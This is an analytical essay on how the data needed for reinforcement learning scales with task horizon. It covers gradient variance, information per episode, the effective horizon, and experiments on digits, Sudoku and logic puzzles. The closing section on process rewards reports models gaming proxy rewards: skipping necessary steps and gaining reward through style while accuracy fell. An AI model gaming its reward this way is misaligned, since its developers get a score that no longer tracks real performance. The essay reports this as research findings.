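The formula takes a few steps to derive. Let *P*(τ) be the probability of an episode τ, and *R* its final reward. The average reward is the sum of *P*(τ)*R* over all possible episodes. Since ∇*P* = *P* ∇log *P*, the gradient of this average is the expected value of *R* ∇log *P*(τ). *P*(τ) is a product of the probabilities π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) that the model gives to each action *a*ₜ in each situation *s*ₜ, and of the environment's own probabilities, which don't depend on the model's parameters. The logarithm turns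 the product into a sum, so one episode gives the estimate

*g* = *R* × Σ ∇log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), summed over *t* = 1 to *T*.

On average, *g* equals the true gradient, but a single estimate is noisy. The probabilities of the possible actions always add up to one, so each term in the sum averages to zero, whatever happened earlier in the episode. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add. A sum of *T* terms has roughly *T* times the variance of a single term, and averaging over *N* episodes divides that variance by *N*.

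In a toy example of this effect, a model presses left or right at each of *T* steps, and a single parameter sets the probability of left, which starts at one half. The reward is 1 if the first press was left and 0 otherwise. With the usual logistic function for the probability, the true gradient is 1/4 for any *T*, but the variance of the gradient estimate *g* is *T*/8 − 1/16. Reducing the standard error to half the gradient takes about 800 episodes if *T* = 100 and 8,000 if *T* = 1,000. The total number of steps rises from about 80,000 to 8 million, so an episode ten times as long requires a hundred times as much data.

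Cotra's perturbation test would miss this need for extra data. If two copies of the model differ slightly in their probability of pressing left, their scores differ by the same amount at any *T*, and it takes the same number of episodes to tell them apart. The extra noise arises because the policy gradient gives credit to all *T* presses when only one mattered.

But *N* stays the same at any episode length if the reward is instead 1 when the agent pressed left most of the time. Every press then slightly affects the chance of reward, and the true gradient grows as √*T*, as fast as the noise does. So the number of episodes needed depends on whether success comes from a few decisive steps or from many small contributions.

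*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* cites gradient variance as support for the proportional rule. It states in a footnote that longer tasks need proportionally more samples, but doesn't specify whether a sample is a step or an episode. If a sample is an episode, the argument implies that the total number of steps grows with the square of the horizon.

### Baselines and discounting

A baseline is an estimate of the expected reward, which the training program subtracts from *R*. Because each step's term averages zero, subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average gradient unchanged. In GRPO, which *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) uses, the model generates several answers to the same question. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

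In the toy case with one decisive press, subtracting the average reward of 0.5 halves the variance at *T* = 100, from about 12.4 to 6.2. The variance still grows in proportion to *T*, because the other 99 presses add noise. Learned value estimates, which predict the final reward from partway through an episode, can remove more of the variance.

Discounting gives early actions less credit for a late reward. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) interprets a discount factor of γ as a 1 − γ chance that the episode ends at each step. Such an episode would last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, or 100 steps if γ = 0.99. The variance of the gradient stops growing once the actual episodes are much longer than that.

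Discounting biases learning against actions whose rewards come late. In the toy case with *T* = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, it cuts the variance about twentyfold but shrinks the signal from the decisive first press by a factor of 23,000. When an episode has several rewards, discounting can also make a small early reward look better than a large late one.

The bias is often worth accepting when data is limited. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that, when planning with a model of the environment estimated from data, a shorter horizon can produce a better policy than the true horizon because it reduces overfitting. Researchers also shorten the horizon in practice. According to the code documentation on PyPI for *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, they used γ = 0.99, a discounted horizon of about 100 steps,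 for Atari games of up to 27,000 steps. On some small grid-world tasks with random disturbances, deep reinforcement learning generally failed without discounting.

### The chance of succeeding at all

A model succeeds at both toy tasks about half the time from the start. On a long task it may almost never succeed, which leaves it little to learn from. If it gets each of *T* steps right independently with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the episode, it succeeds with probability *p*^*T*.

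At *p* = 0.99, a model completes 37% of 100-step tasks, but only one in 23,000 of 1,000-step tasks. It therefore needs an average of about 270 steps of experience per success on the shorter task and 23 million on the longer one, so a task ten times as long requires 85,000 times as much experience per success. If a GRPO group contains 16 attempts at the longer task, only about one group in 1,400 will include a success. In the other groups, every reward equals the group mean, so the model learns nothing from them.

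Raising *p* to 0.999 brings the success rate at 1,000 steps back to 37%. More generally, the success rate stays near 37% if the error rate per step falls in proportion to 1/*T*. A developer can therefore avoid the exponential growth in data by starting from a reliable pretrained model, or by lengthening tasks only as the model improves. The formula underestimates the success rate when a model can notice and correct its mistakes. It fits training from scratch well when the task has only one narrow path to success.

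### Bits per episode

Even when a model does succeed, a pass-or-fail reward carries little information. The essay *bits per sample* uses the standard formula for a model that passes a fraction *p* of its attempts. Each result carries at most

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A pass/fail result provides on average 1 bit of information if the model passes half the time, and about 0.08 bits if it passes 1% of the time. In supervised learning, seeing a correct answer that the model had given a 1% probability provides −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits.

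This is perhaps the clearest argument for the proportional rule. The limit per episode is the same however long the episode is, so the maximum information per step falls as 1/*T*. If a skill takes a fixed number of bits to learn and the pass rate stays the same, the total number of steps is proportional to *T*. If longer tasks also have a lower pass rate, the number of steps grows faster than *T*. A drop in the pass rate from 50% to 1% multiplies the minimum number of episodes by about 12.

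Next-token prediction provides far more information per token than reinforcement learning. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that it provides no more than 16 bits per token early in pretraining and about 3 bits later, when the model can already predict much of the text. In reinforcement learning, reasoning episodes of more than 10,000 tokens provide less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and agent tasks might provide less than 1 bit per million. At a pass rate of 1%, a 10,000-token episode provides at most 8 millionths of a bit per token, about 370,000 times less than late pretraining.

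These figures are upper limits on the information available, and a model may learn less. A reward with partial credit can carry more than one bit. Oxford AIGI also points out that some bits are more useful than others, because whether an attempt succeeded always bears on the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly matters.

The limit also doesn't show how many bits a skill requires, and a pretrained model may need very few. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports an experiment in which researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems by adjusting an add-on with only 3 million parameters. It learned as well as a model with all its parameters adjusted. The run involved about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model received at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million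 bits from 5.3 million episodes. At 3 bits per token, pretraining provides that much in under 2 million tokens. (The experiment doesn't measure how much the model learned, since 3 million parameters could store far more than 320,000 bits.)

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that most of the information in pretraining concerns details irrelevant to a given task, whereas all the information in a reward concerns success. It adds that pretraining has already brought the model close to the required behaviour, so a few relevant bits are enough. The essay acknowledges that reinforcement learning could not teach language from scratch in this way.

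One of its comparisons is weak evidence about the value of more bits. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than policy gradients, even though imitation gives feedback on every token. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which attempts succeeded.

### "Horizon-free" bounds

For some problems, theorists have proved that *N* need not grow with *T* at all. Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, asked whether long planning horizons make learning harder without certain technical assumptions. They conjectured that the minimum number of episodes is proportional to *T*, according to Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*. Wang and colleagues refuted this in 2020 with a method that needs only logarithmically more episodes as *T* grows, though it takes an impractical amount of computation.

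Zhang and colleagues then found an efficient algorithm. In a problem with *S* possible states and *A* possible actions, it gets within ε of the best achievable reward after about

*SA*/ε² + *S*²*A*/ε

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is also the minimum for a contextual bandit, a problem with only one step, where the reward follows immediately. With 10 states, 4 actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 8,000 episodes, whether an episode lasts a hundred steps or a million.

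Later work removed the remaining logarithm. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) did so for a fixed number of states and actions, but its bound on the number of episodes grows exponentially with the number of states. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched the leading term for one-step problems, but its bound has an additional term of *S*⁸*A*³/ε, which comes to 64 billion episodes in the same small example.

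These results count episodes, and each episode still takes *T* steps, so total experience remains proportional to *T*. The proportional rule therefore holds for the problems they cover, if several assumptions are true.

The most restrictive assumption is that the number of states is small. A language model's state is all the text so far, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. The environment must also follow the same rules at every step. If the rules can change from step to step, there is more to learn in a longer episode, and Zhang and colleagues note that the loss of reward during learning must then grow in proportion to √*T*. The number of episodes needed therefore grows in proportion to *T*, and the number of steps in proportion to *T*².

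The bounds also assume that the total reward for an episode is at most 1, so longer episodes don't offer larger rewards. The algorithms favor actions they have rarely tried, whereas most practical systems explore more or less at random. The match with one-step problems holds for worst cases, and *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) notes that a difference reappears in bounds that account for how much better the best action is than the others.

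### Lookahead from random play

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tried to explain why random exploration works as often as it does. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, any algorithm may have to try about half of the *A*^*T* possible sequences. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, this worst case would take about 10²⁵ steps of experience. Two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, solved it in under 1.5 million steps.

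Their "effective horizon", unlike Cotra's, measures how far ahead an algorithm must search to find the best next action if it plays at random after that. Imagine a program that tries every sequence of *k* actions, finishes each one with random play, repeats this *m* times and chooses the first action of the sequence with the best average score. It then does the same for the next step, until the end of the episode. The effective horizon is the smallest value of

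*k* + log_*A*(*m*)

that lets the program find the best policy at least half the time. The program needs *T*² × *A*^*k* × *m* steps in total, so its cost is exponential in the effective horizon instead of the full length of the episode.

The effective horizon is about as long as the episode when only one complete sequence of actions earns a reward. It is very short when every good action earns a point, and just as short if the program gets all the points at the end. Delay alone therefore doesn't make a task hard by this measure. A good first action raises the average final score even if the remaining actions are random, so a program can recognise it by trying it and then acting at random.

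But long episodes can still require many steps when the effective horizon is short. In the example where every good action earns a point, the effective horizon is roughly 1 + log_*A*(*T*). It appears as an exponent in the bound on the number of steps, so the logarithm adds another factor of *T* and the bound grows as *T*³. This bound applies to a simple program and may be far above what better methods need.

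Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 short game and grid-world tasks, with episodes mostly between 10 and 200 steps. In 104 of them, choosing the action that scores best when followed by random play was optimal. PPO solved 77% of those 104 tasks within 5 million steps, but only 29% of the rest. Across the tasks PPO solved, the effective-horizon bound had a rank correlation of 0.81 with how much experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. The effective-horizon bound was typically off by a factor of 31, and the worst-case bound by a factor of 70 billion.

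The measure can also use a pretrained policy in place of random play, and the paper reports that this version accurately predicted how much pretraining would help PPO. This matters for language models, whose starting policy is far from random. A task with a long effective horizon for an untrained model could have a short one for a model that already does most of the steps well.

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to neural networks and to tasks with random disturbances. It introduced an algorithm, SQIRL, that explores at random and looks only a few steps ahead. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed. The evidence still comes from games, mostly short ones, and calculating the effective horizon requires a list of every state the game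 can reach, which nobody could make for a task like running a company.

### When cost grows slower or faster than the horizon

If a model learns from scratch from a single reward at the end of each episode, none of these arguments gives a reason for *N* to fall as episodes get longer. For the total amount of training to grow more slowly than the horizon, the model needs another source of learning. One is feedback during the episode, such as process rewards, which makes each data point shorter than the episode. Another is training on shorter tasks. The skills learned there can leave the model needing so little training on long episodes that their length hardly affects the total, just as fine-tuning takes little training compared with pretraining.

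The data needed for training grows in proportion to the horizon when the number of episodes stays the same. This can happen if, as the horizon grows, the pass rate stays the same, the skill takes the same number of bits to learn, and the training method extracts about the same share of the available information. This is plausible when many steps contribute to the result, or when the environment is small and follows the same rules throughout.

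The amount of data needed can grow as *T*², rather than in proportion to the horizon *T*, when a few decisive steps are hidden among many irrelevant ones or when each stage of the task has its own rules to learn. If success also requires a long unbroken run of correct steps, and the model's error rate doesn't fall, the growth is exponential. Running a company seems to have all three features to some degree, so theory gives little reason to expect a model to learn it from yearly results alone with data that grows only in proportion to the horizon.

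## Experiments that vary the horizon

An ideal test of the proportional rule would lengthen the delay between actions and feedback, leave the rest of the task unchanged, and measure how much experience a model needs to reach the same level of skill. The experiments that come closest use handwritten digits, Sudoku grids and logic puzzles. Their results differ on how the required experience scales with the horizon, partly because each experiment lengthens something different.

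### A digit-recognition task with an adjustable horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, built a toy task from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. At each step, the model sees a random digit and names it. It immediately receives a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Its answer doesn't affect which digit comes next, and the task has no episodes.

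Feedback in this task is always immediate, so the researchers lengthened the horizon artificially, by making the learning algorithm worse at credit assignment. The algorithm also credits each answer with the rewards for later digits, and gives a reward *k* steps later a weight of γ^*k*. They set

γ = 1 − 2/(*h* + 1),

where *h* is the horizon in steps. At *h* = 1, γ is zero and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. At *h* = 256, the longest horizon they tried, γ is about 0.992. The average delay of the credited rewards is then the same as if the algorithm gave equal weight to the current reward and the next 255. All of those later rewards are noise, because the current answer can't influence them.

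The amount of noise follows from a geometric series. The later rewards add γ² + γ⁴ + … = γ²/(1 − γ²) times the variance of a single reward, and substituting the formula for γ turns this into (*h* + 1/*h* − 2)/4. The paper accordingly derives a gradient variance of approximately

Σ + Π × (*h* + 1/*h* − 2).

Σ is the noise inherent in the task, Π comes from imperfect credit assignment, and neither depends on *h*. Both are matrices, but they can be treated as numbers here. Once *h* exceeds a few steps, 1/*h* is negligible, so the variance is affine in *h*, meaning a constant plus a multiple of *h*. A training program can offset *c* times as much variance with batches *c* times as large, so the number of digits needed to reach a given accuracy should also be affine in *h*.

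To check this, Hilton and colleagues trained networks, the largest 512 times the size of the smallest, on about 34 million digits each and counted how many digits each needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts closely fit an affine function of *h*, but the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the count fell as *h* rose, and the researchers suspected that poorly tuned settings were the cause.

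An affine function can be far from proportional. Suppose, for illustration, that Σ is 100 times as large as Π. Raising *h* from 1 to 10 then increases the data needed by less than 10%, and raising it from 1 to 100 roughly doubles it. The data requirement approaches proportionality only at longer horizons: raising *h* from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies it by about nine. The exponent β in *H*^β is therefore close to zero at first, reaches about 0.5 when the two parts of the variance are equal, and then approaches 1. The experiment can't establish where a realistic task would lie on this curve, because the relative size of the two parts depends on the task, the model and the target accuracy.

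The toy task also leaves out much of what makes long horizons hard, since the model never has to explore and receives a reward at every step. Hilton and colleagues point out that Cotra's effective horizon length includes reward sparsity and noise, which they leave to future work. Because of the affine function's constant term, long horizons require less data than the proportional rule implies, but sparse rewards could increase the amount needed. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

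Cotra's perturbation test would give the same *H* at every setting of *h*, so it would not detect the extra cost, as in the toy case with one decisive press. The experiment therefore measures the cost of poor credit assignment on a task whose feedback stays immediate.

### Scaling laws in games and the biological anchors

The same paper covers a one-on-one version of Dota 2 and three games from Procgen, a benchmark of simple video games with randomly generated levels. Game scores are an awkward measure for this purpose because they don't rise smoothly with skill. In the Procgen shooter StarPilot, a model needs some ability to aim and dodge to score 5 or 10 points, but not much more to score 15 or 20.

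Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the smallest amount of compute with which a model of any size in the same family can reach that score. If the cheapest way to reach 15 points takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, then every model that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOP, however much compute its own training used. With this measure, the learning curves fit a formula of the same kind as the one for language models:

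*I*^(−*b*) = (*N*₀/*N*)^*m* + (*E*₀/*E*)^*n*.

*I* is intrinsic performance, *N* is the number of parameters, *E* is the number of steps of experience, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Under this formula, the best model size for a compute budget *C* grows as *C*^*x*, where *x* = 1/(1 + *m*/*n*). Since compute is proportional to *N* × *E*, the data needed grows with model size as *N*^((1 − *x*)/*x*), so the exponent (1 − *x*)/*x* corresponds to Cotra's α.

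Across the games and the digit task, *x* ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8, which corresponds to α from 1.5 down to 0.25. Cotra's central value of 0.8 corresponds to *x* ≈ 0.56, and Chinchilla's exponent of 1 to *x* = 0.5. The researchers warn against taking their exponents literally, because they took snapshots from single training runs instead of tuning a separate run for each budget, and some models had too little training. They leave open whether careful measurement would give *x* = 0.5 in every domain.

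The paper's discussion of the biological anchors supports part of Cotra's method. The exponents for reinforcement learning fall in a similar range to those for text and images, while the multiplier varies by orders of magnitude. For instance, the digit task at *h* = 1 and Dota 2 have very similar exponents, but a model of the same size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2. (An earlier study of generative models had found a factor of about 20 between small images and text.) Longer horizons could account for this gap, and Hilton and colleagues call them a plausible mechanism. But Dota 2 also requires exploration and long sequences of dependent decisions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the horizon.

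The paper describes its affine result as validating and refining Cotra's analysis of the proportional rule. As the horizon of a fixed task increases, compute eventually grows in proportion to the horizon, with the same exponent for model size. The researchers say it is unclear whether the constant term is negligible for any realistic task.

The digit task gave some support to the idea that plotting compute against model size produces parallel lines for tasks with different horizons. A longer horizon mainly shifted the line towards more compute. It also changed the slope, but the larger models hadn't trained for long enough at the longer horizons to show whether that change was real. Hilton and colleagues speculate that the horizon grows during training, as a model masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback. In that case, the lines might not be parallel,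 because horizon could change the exponent as well as the multiplier.

### Longer tasks with unchanged rules

Later experiments with language models include the exploration and delayed reward that the digit task leaves out. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that share the same decision rules and reasoning and differ only in how many actions they require. The tasks included Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. According to an index entry on the study, *horizon length*, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and the number of empty cells in a 9×9 Sudoku grid set the horizon. This control is clever but perhaps imperfect, because a grid with more empty cells usually offers fewer clues for each deduction.

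Increasing the horizon alone made training severely unstable, and the index entry reports "catastrophic collapse". Kim and colleagues attribute this to difficulty exploring and working out which decision caused the result. *From Outcomes to Actions*, another 2026 paper on language agents, notes that the variance of returns can grow exponentially with the horizon.

The exploration problem depends heavily on how good the model already is. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) used Sudoku puzzles that take at least 5, 10 or 15 moves, with only a pass or fail at the end. If a model gets 95% of moves right and can't recover from an error, it needs 1.7 times as many attempts per success at 15 moves as at 5. If it gets 70% right, it needs 35 times as many at 15 moves as at 5.

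A training run that collapses never reaches the target, so it can't be plotted on a curve of data needed against horizon length. But the collapse may be due to the training method as much as the task. *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) attributes it to too little exploration, which leaves most GRPO groups without a success. A lone success then gets too much weight, 3.9 in a group of 16, compared with 1 for each success when half the attempts succeed. The paper argues that with enough exploration, the same hard tasks become the most valuable training data. At a pass rate of 1%, though, a model needs about 230 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success.

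Kim and colleagues instead shortened the horizon by letting the agent bundle several steps into one action and by breaking the overall goal into subgoals. If one action fills three cells, a puzzle with 15 empty cells takes five actions instead of 15. Both changes made training more stable and improved performance, according to the lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. Bundling can't improve the odds if each bundle fails as often as its three steps would separately, so the gain from bundling must come from fewer errors per cell or from easier credit assignment. Artificially extending the horizon again during training led to eventual collapse, according to the index entry. This suggests that the length itself caused the collapse, since the rules of the puzzle stayed the same.

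Allowing more steps can help or hurt training, depending on the task. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports that a longer fixed limit of 50 interactions per attempt helped agents on AppWorld, a benchmark whose tasks involve several apps, but hurt performance and made training unstable on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. Extra steps help when the task requires them and otherwise mostly add noise, like the later rewards in the digit task.

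### Training cost and the depth of a proof

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, fitted a curve to the amount of training needed at different reasoning depths. They generated logic puzzles from facts such as "Alice has fur" and rules such as "if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", with random strings in place of the predicates. Each puzzle offers four conclusions, only one of which follows from the facts. The depth *D* is the number of levels of inference between the facts and the conclusion. The model reasons in writing and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

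For each maximum depth *D*, the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on puzzles of every depth up to *D*. They counted the training steps each copy needed to get 90% of unseen puzzles right. In all five versions of the logic, the count grew as a power of *D*, which fitted better than an exponential. Richer versions had larger exponents. The table shows three of the five versions.

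| Rules in the puzzles | Exponent for training steps | Exponent for FLOP | Increase in FLOP when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If–then" only | 1.05 | 1.44 | 2.7 times |
| With "and" | 1.67 | 2.26 | 4.8 times |
| With "and", "not", "or" and "for all" | 2.60 | 3.12 | 8.7 times |

If depth stands in for horizon, the proportional rule predicts an exponent of 1 for FLOP, so doubling the depth doubles the FLOP. All three measured exponents are higher. Cotra's formula also assumes that a model needs the same number of attempts at every depth. Each training step updates the model on about the same number of attempts, so the formula predicts an exponent of zero for steps. The measured exponents for steps are even further from the prediction than those for FLOP.

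Deeper proofs are also harder, so the experiment doesn't separate difficulty from length. In the version with "and", the total tokens generated grew as *D*^2.06 and the number of training steps as *D*^1.67. Doubling the depth therefore made each training step only about 1.3 times as long in tokens, while the total number of tokens more than quadrupled. Most of that increase came from the need for more attempts.

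The range of depths was also small. With the richest logic, the deepest training puzzles had a depth of 14, so the curve provides little evidence about horizons a million times longer. The four answer options also rule out the worst effect of long horizons, because a model that only guesses still succeeds a quarter of the time, and about 90% of groups of eight guesses contain at least one success. Growth could be much faster on tasks where guessing almost never works. *h1* (2025) proves for a simplified model that training directly on long tasks, with a reward only at the end, requires a batch size that grows exponentially with the horizon.

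The exponent also depended on which puzzle depths were used in training and in what order. In the version with "and", training only on puzzles of the maximum depth gave an exponent of 2.36 for training steps. Mixing all depths gave 1.70, and a curriculum that gradually increased the depth gave 1.33. If these curves held over a tenfold increase in depth, the number of training steps would rise by factors of about 230, 50 and 21. The exponent also varied with the algorithm, from 2.05 for plain GRPO to 1.65 and 1.70 for two related methods. A forecaster therefore can't assign a single exponent to a task without knowing how developers will train the model.

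*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) found a ceiling on a related skill, how many steps ahead a model can reason without writing the steps down. A curriculum extended this lookahead, but the gains shrank as training compute increased, along a saturating exponential. If the curve has its simplest form,

lookahead = *L* × (1 − e^(−*C*/*C*₀)),

then reaching 10% of the maximum *L* takes 0.11 × *C*₀ of compute, reaching half takes 0.69 × *C*₀, and reaching 99% takes 4.6 × *C*₀. The cost is close to proportional at first, and beyond the maximum no amount of training is enough. Models that write out their reasoning, like those of Wang and colleagues, may be able to avoid this ceiling.

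### Transfer from short tasks to longer ones

Transfer from short tasks could make the exponent matter less. Kim and colleagues found that models trained with reduced horizons did better on longer versions of the same tasks, without further training. They call this horizon generalization. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach had used the term in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) for agents that train on nearby goals and then reach distant ones.

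In other experiments, this transfer was limited. Wang and colleagues tested models on proofs deeper than any in their training data. Models trained to depths of 12 and 14 with the richest logic kept some of their accuracy beyond those depths, but did no better than guessing at about three times the training depth.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports a sharper drop. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on correct examples of four-step workflows. The model then completed every four-step workflow, but only 25% of those with eight steps and none with 16. Even when the researchers supplied the correct earlier steps, its accuracy on steps after the fourth was 68.8% in the eight-step workflows and 50.4% in the 16-step ones. At those rates, it would get the last four steps of an eight-step workflow right about 22% of the time, close to the observed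 25%, and the last 12 steps of a 16-step workflow right about once in 3,700 attempts.

Slow feedback did not cause this failure, because the training examples gave the right answer at every step. Training directly on the longer workflows improved the results. The researchers kept the number of example actions fixed at 800, divided into 200 workflows of four steps, 100 of eight or 50 of 16. They caution that their runs don't support a controlled ranking of data efficiency. Longer workflows also left the model with more accumulated material to keep track of, so length was not the only thing that changed.

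A factor of two or three is small compared with the factor of a million between the median horizons of Cotra's short and long anchors. If transfer across a factor of three worked at every scale, which none of these experiments tested, a curriculum would need about 13 stages to get from 32 seconds to a year. The later stages would still need some training data with horizons of weeks or months.

### Epoch AI's case against using horizon in forecasts

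*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* reaches what it calls a weak conclusion, that forecasters can't use the hypothesis in practice to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. One reason is that measured scaling exponents differ widely between tasks, but the hypothesis requires a single one. The review doesn't treat this variation as a refutation, because the measurements are noisy and some were probably wrong. Even experienced researchers got the exponent for language wrong before Chinchilla. The review's author still thought it more likely than not that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to parameter count.

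Errors in measuring the exponent α make horizons hard to measure, even if the hypothesis is true. Suppose two tasks need the same amount of data for a model with a million parameters, but an experimenter measures α as 1.0 for one and 0.9 for the other. Extrapolated to 10¹⁴ parameters, the data requirements would differ by a factor of 10^0.8, or about six. The experimenter could mistake this for a sixfold difference in horizon.

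The review describes two ways to estimate a task's horizon. One is to fit scaling laws to training runs on that task. This requires careful tuning and many experiments, so only a handful of organisations could do it, and only for training methods that already exist. The other is to reason about how long the task's feedback loops are. A simple version of this probably overestimates the horizon, because someone learning to run a company gets much of the relevant feedback well before the yearly results. Nobody knows how to divide such a task into shorter parts or how much weight to give each one. Loose terminology also makes horizons harder to estimate. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that researchers writing about language agents often confuse the number of steps a task requires with the amount of text a model can take in and with whether information persists between sessions.

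The other main reason for the review's conclusion is that transfer and curricula can replace much of the long-horizon training. The reviewer thought the hypothesis might still hold for direct training without them, and proposed, but did not test, splitting a training run into phases with different horizons and estimating the compute for each separately. Wang and colleagues' results on logic puzzles suggest that adding up these estimates would not be enough, because practice on shallow proofs reduced the training needed to learn deeper ones.

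In the comments, the review's author recommends keeping a broad distribution over horizons, as Cotra did, and perhaps giving more weight to short ones, arguing that developers have already turned many long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones, such as in language-model pretraining. This is reasonable evidence for tasks that resemble those successes, but weaker evidence for tasks such as running a company, where developers would first have to find out which short tasks teach the necessary skills.

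## Methods that shorten the feedback horizon

Developers rarely have to train a model only on full-length attempts at a task. They can often give it feedback sooner, train it on shorter versions of the task, or work out which of its actions mattered. In 2020, Cotra listed six ways to shorten the horizon, and most of today's methods are versions of them. How much data these methods save depends largely on whether anyone can judge unfinished work correctly.

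### Cotra's list

Developers can shorten the feedback horizon by using human judgement as a quick proxy for long-term value. A model can imitate experts, or people can reward actions that they expect to have good long-term results. Cotra adds that the second approach may need few human ratings. If predicting a person's approval requires a much smaller network than acting well, developers can train a small reward model on a modest number of ratings and then use it to score the large model many more times.

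Developers can also build long decisions from short reasoning steps, or rely on skills learned on short tasks carrying over to longer ones. Some work comes in short episodes anyway; besides venture capital, she mentions parts of IT and security.

Some long-horizon behaviour may be simple enough to learn from few examples. In her example, a simulated body must walk left for 10,000 steps. The weighted average horizon is only about 2 steps if moving takes a million parameters and choosing the direction takes 100. It rises to 100 steps if choosing the direction takes 10,000 parameters, only about 1% of the network. The average is also right only if each skill needs data in proportion to its parameters. If data instead grows with parameters to the power 0.8, her usual exponent, smaller skills need more data per parameter and the 2 steps would become about 7.

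Finally, the model may not have to run while the consequences of its actions play out. Suppose it spends an hour writing a pricing plan, and a simulated market then runs for 90 days, or 2,160 hours. If simulating an hour of the market takes 1% as much computation as running the model for an hour, the whole episode takes as much computation as running the model for about 23 hours, rather than more than 2,000. But the result is just as noisy, and the model has to try just as many plans. With real customers, each result would also take 90 days to arrive.

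Cotra expected developers to combine these approaches. They might start with jobs that take hours or days, find that most skills learned on five-minute tasks carry over, and use human feedback and decomposition for the rest. People could keep doing the tasks that were still too expensive to train models for.

### A ten-hour task with 40 checks

Suppose an agent works for ten subjective hours and gets a single pass-or-fail score at the end. If a reliable checker instead scores the work every 15 minutes, each attempt provides 40 signals. Under the proportional rule, collecting a thousand data points takes 10,000 hours of experience when the agent is scored only at the end, and 250 hours when it is scored every 15 minutes.

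The saving could be more than 40-fold. Suppose a 10-hour task succeeds only if the agent gets all 40 of its 15-minute stretches right, and the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. It then succeeds in 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%, of its attempts, so it needs about 68 attempts, or 680 hours, per success. At 80% per stretch, it needs about 75,000 hours.

At a pass rate of 1.5%, a final score carries at most 0.11 bits. The 40 checks carry up to 19 bits in total, about 170 times as much, and they reveal which stretches went wrong. (This assumes that the checker can still judge later stretches fairly after an earlier one has failed.)

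Random mistakes by the checker reduce the gain only moderately. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the formula. If the checker passes a fraction ρ⁺ of bad work and fails a fraction ρ⁻ of good work, the difference in average reward between good and bad work shrinks by a factor of

*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If the checker misjudges 20% of bad stretches and 10% of good ones, *J* (1 minus the two error rates) is 0.7. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/*J*², so it is about double what an error-free checker would need, and a 40-fold reduction in samples becomes about 20-fold.

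Passing every check is still weaker evidence than a good final score. With the same checker, if one stretch in ten is bad, a stretch that passes is sound 97.6% of the time, but only about 38% of attempts that pass all 40 checks are sound throughout.

### Process rewards and the proxy objection

Process rewards turn such checks into training feedback. The developer splits each solution into steps. A process reward model, usually a network trained on labelled steps, estimates the probability that each step is correct, given the question and everything written so far. In one version, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each step's reward is the logarithm of this probability. A step with an estimated 99% chance of being correct gets −0.01, and one with a 10% chance gets −2.3.

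A short-horizon proxy can reward the wrong thing. Even the logarithmic formula has this problem on its own. Its rewards are never above zero, so a model can raise its total by leaving out necessary steps.

Learned scores can fail much more badly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Agrawal in which a process reward model scored whole answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reward diverged from true accuracy, which fell from 71% to 31% on the school maths problems of GSM8K. In another experiment they cite, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, which means much of the gain came from style.

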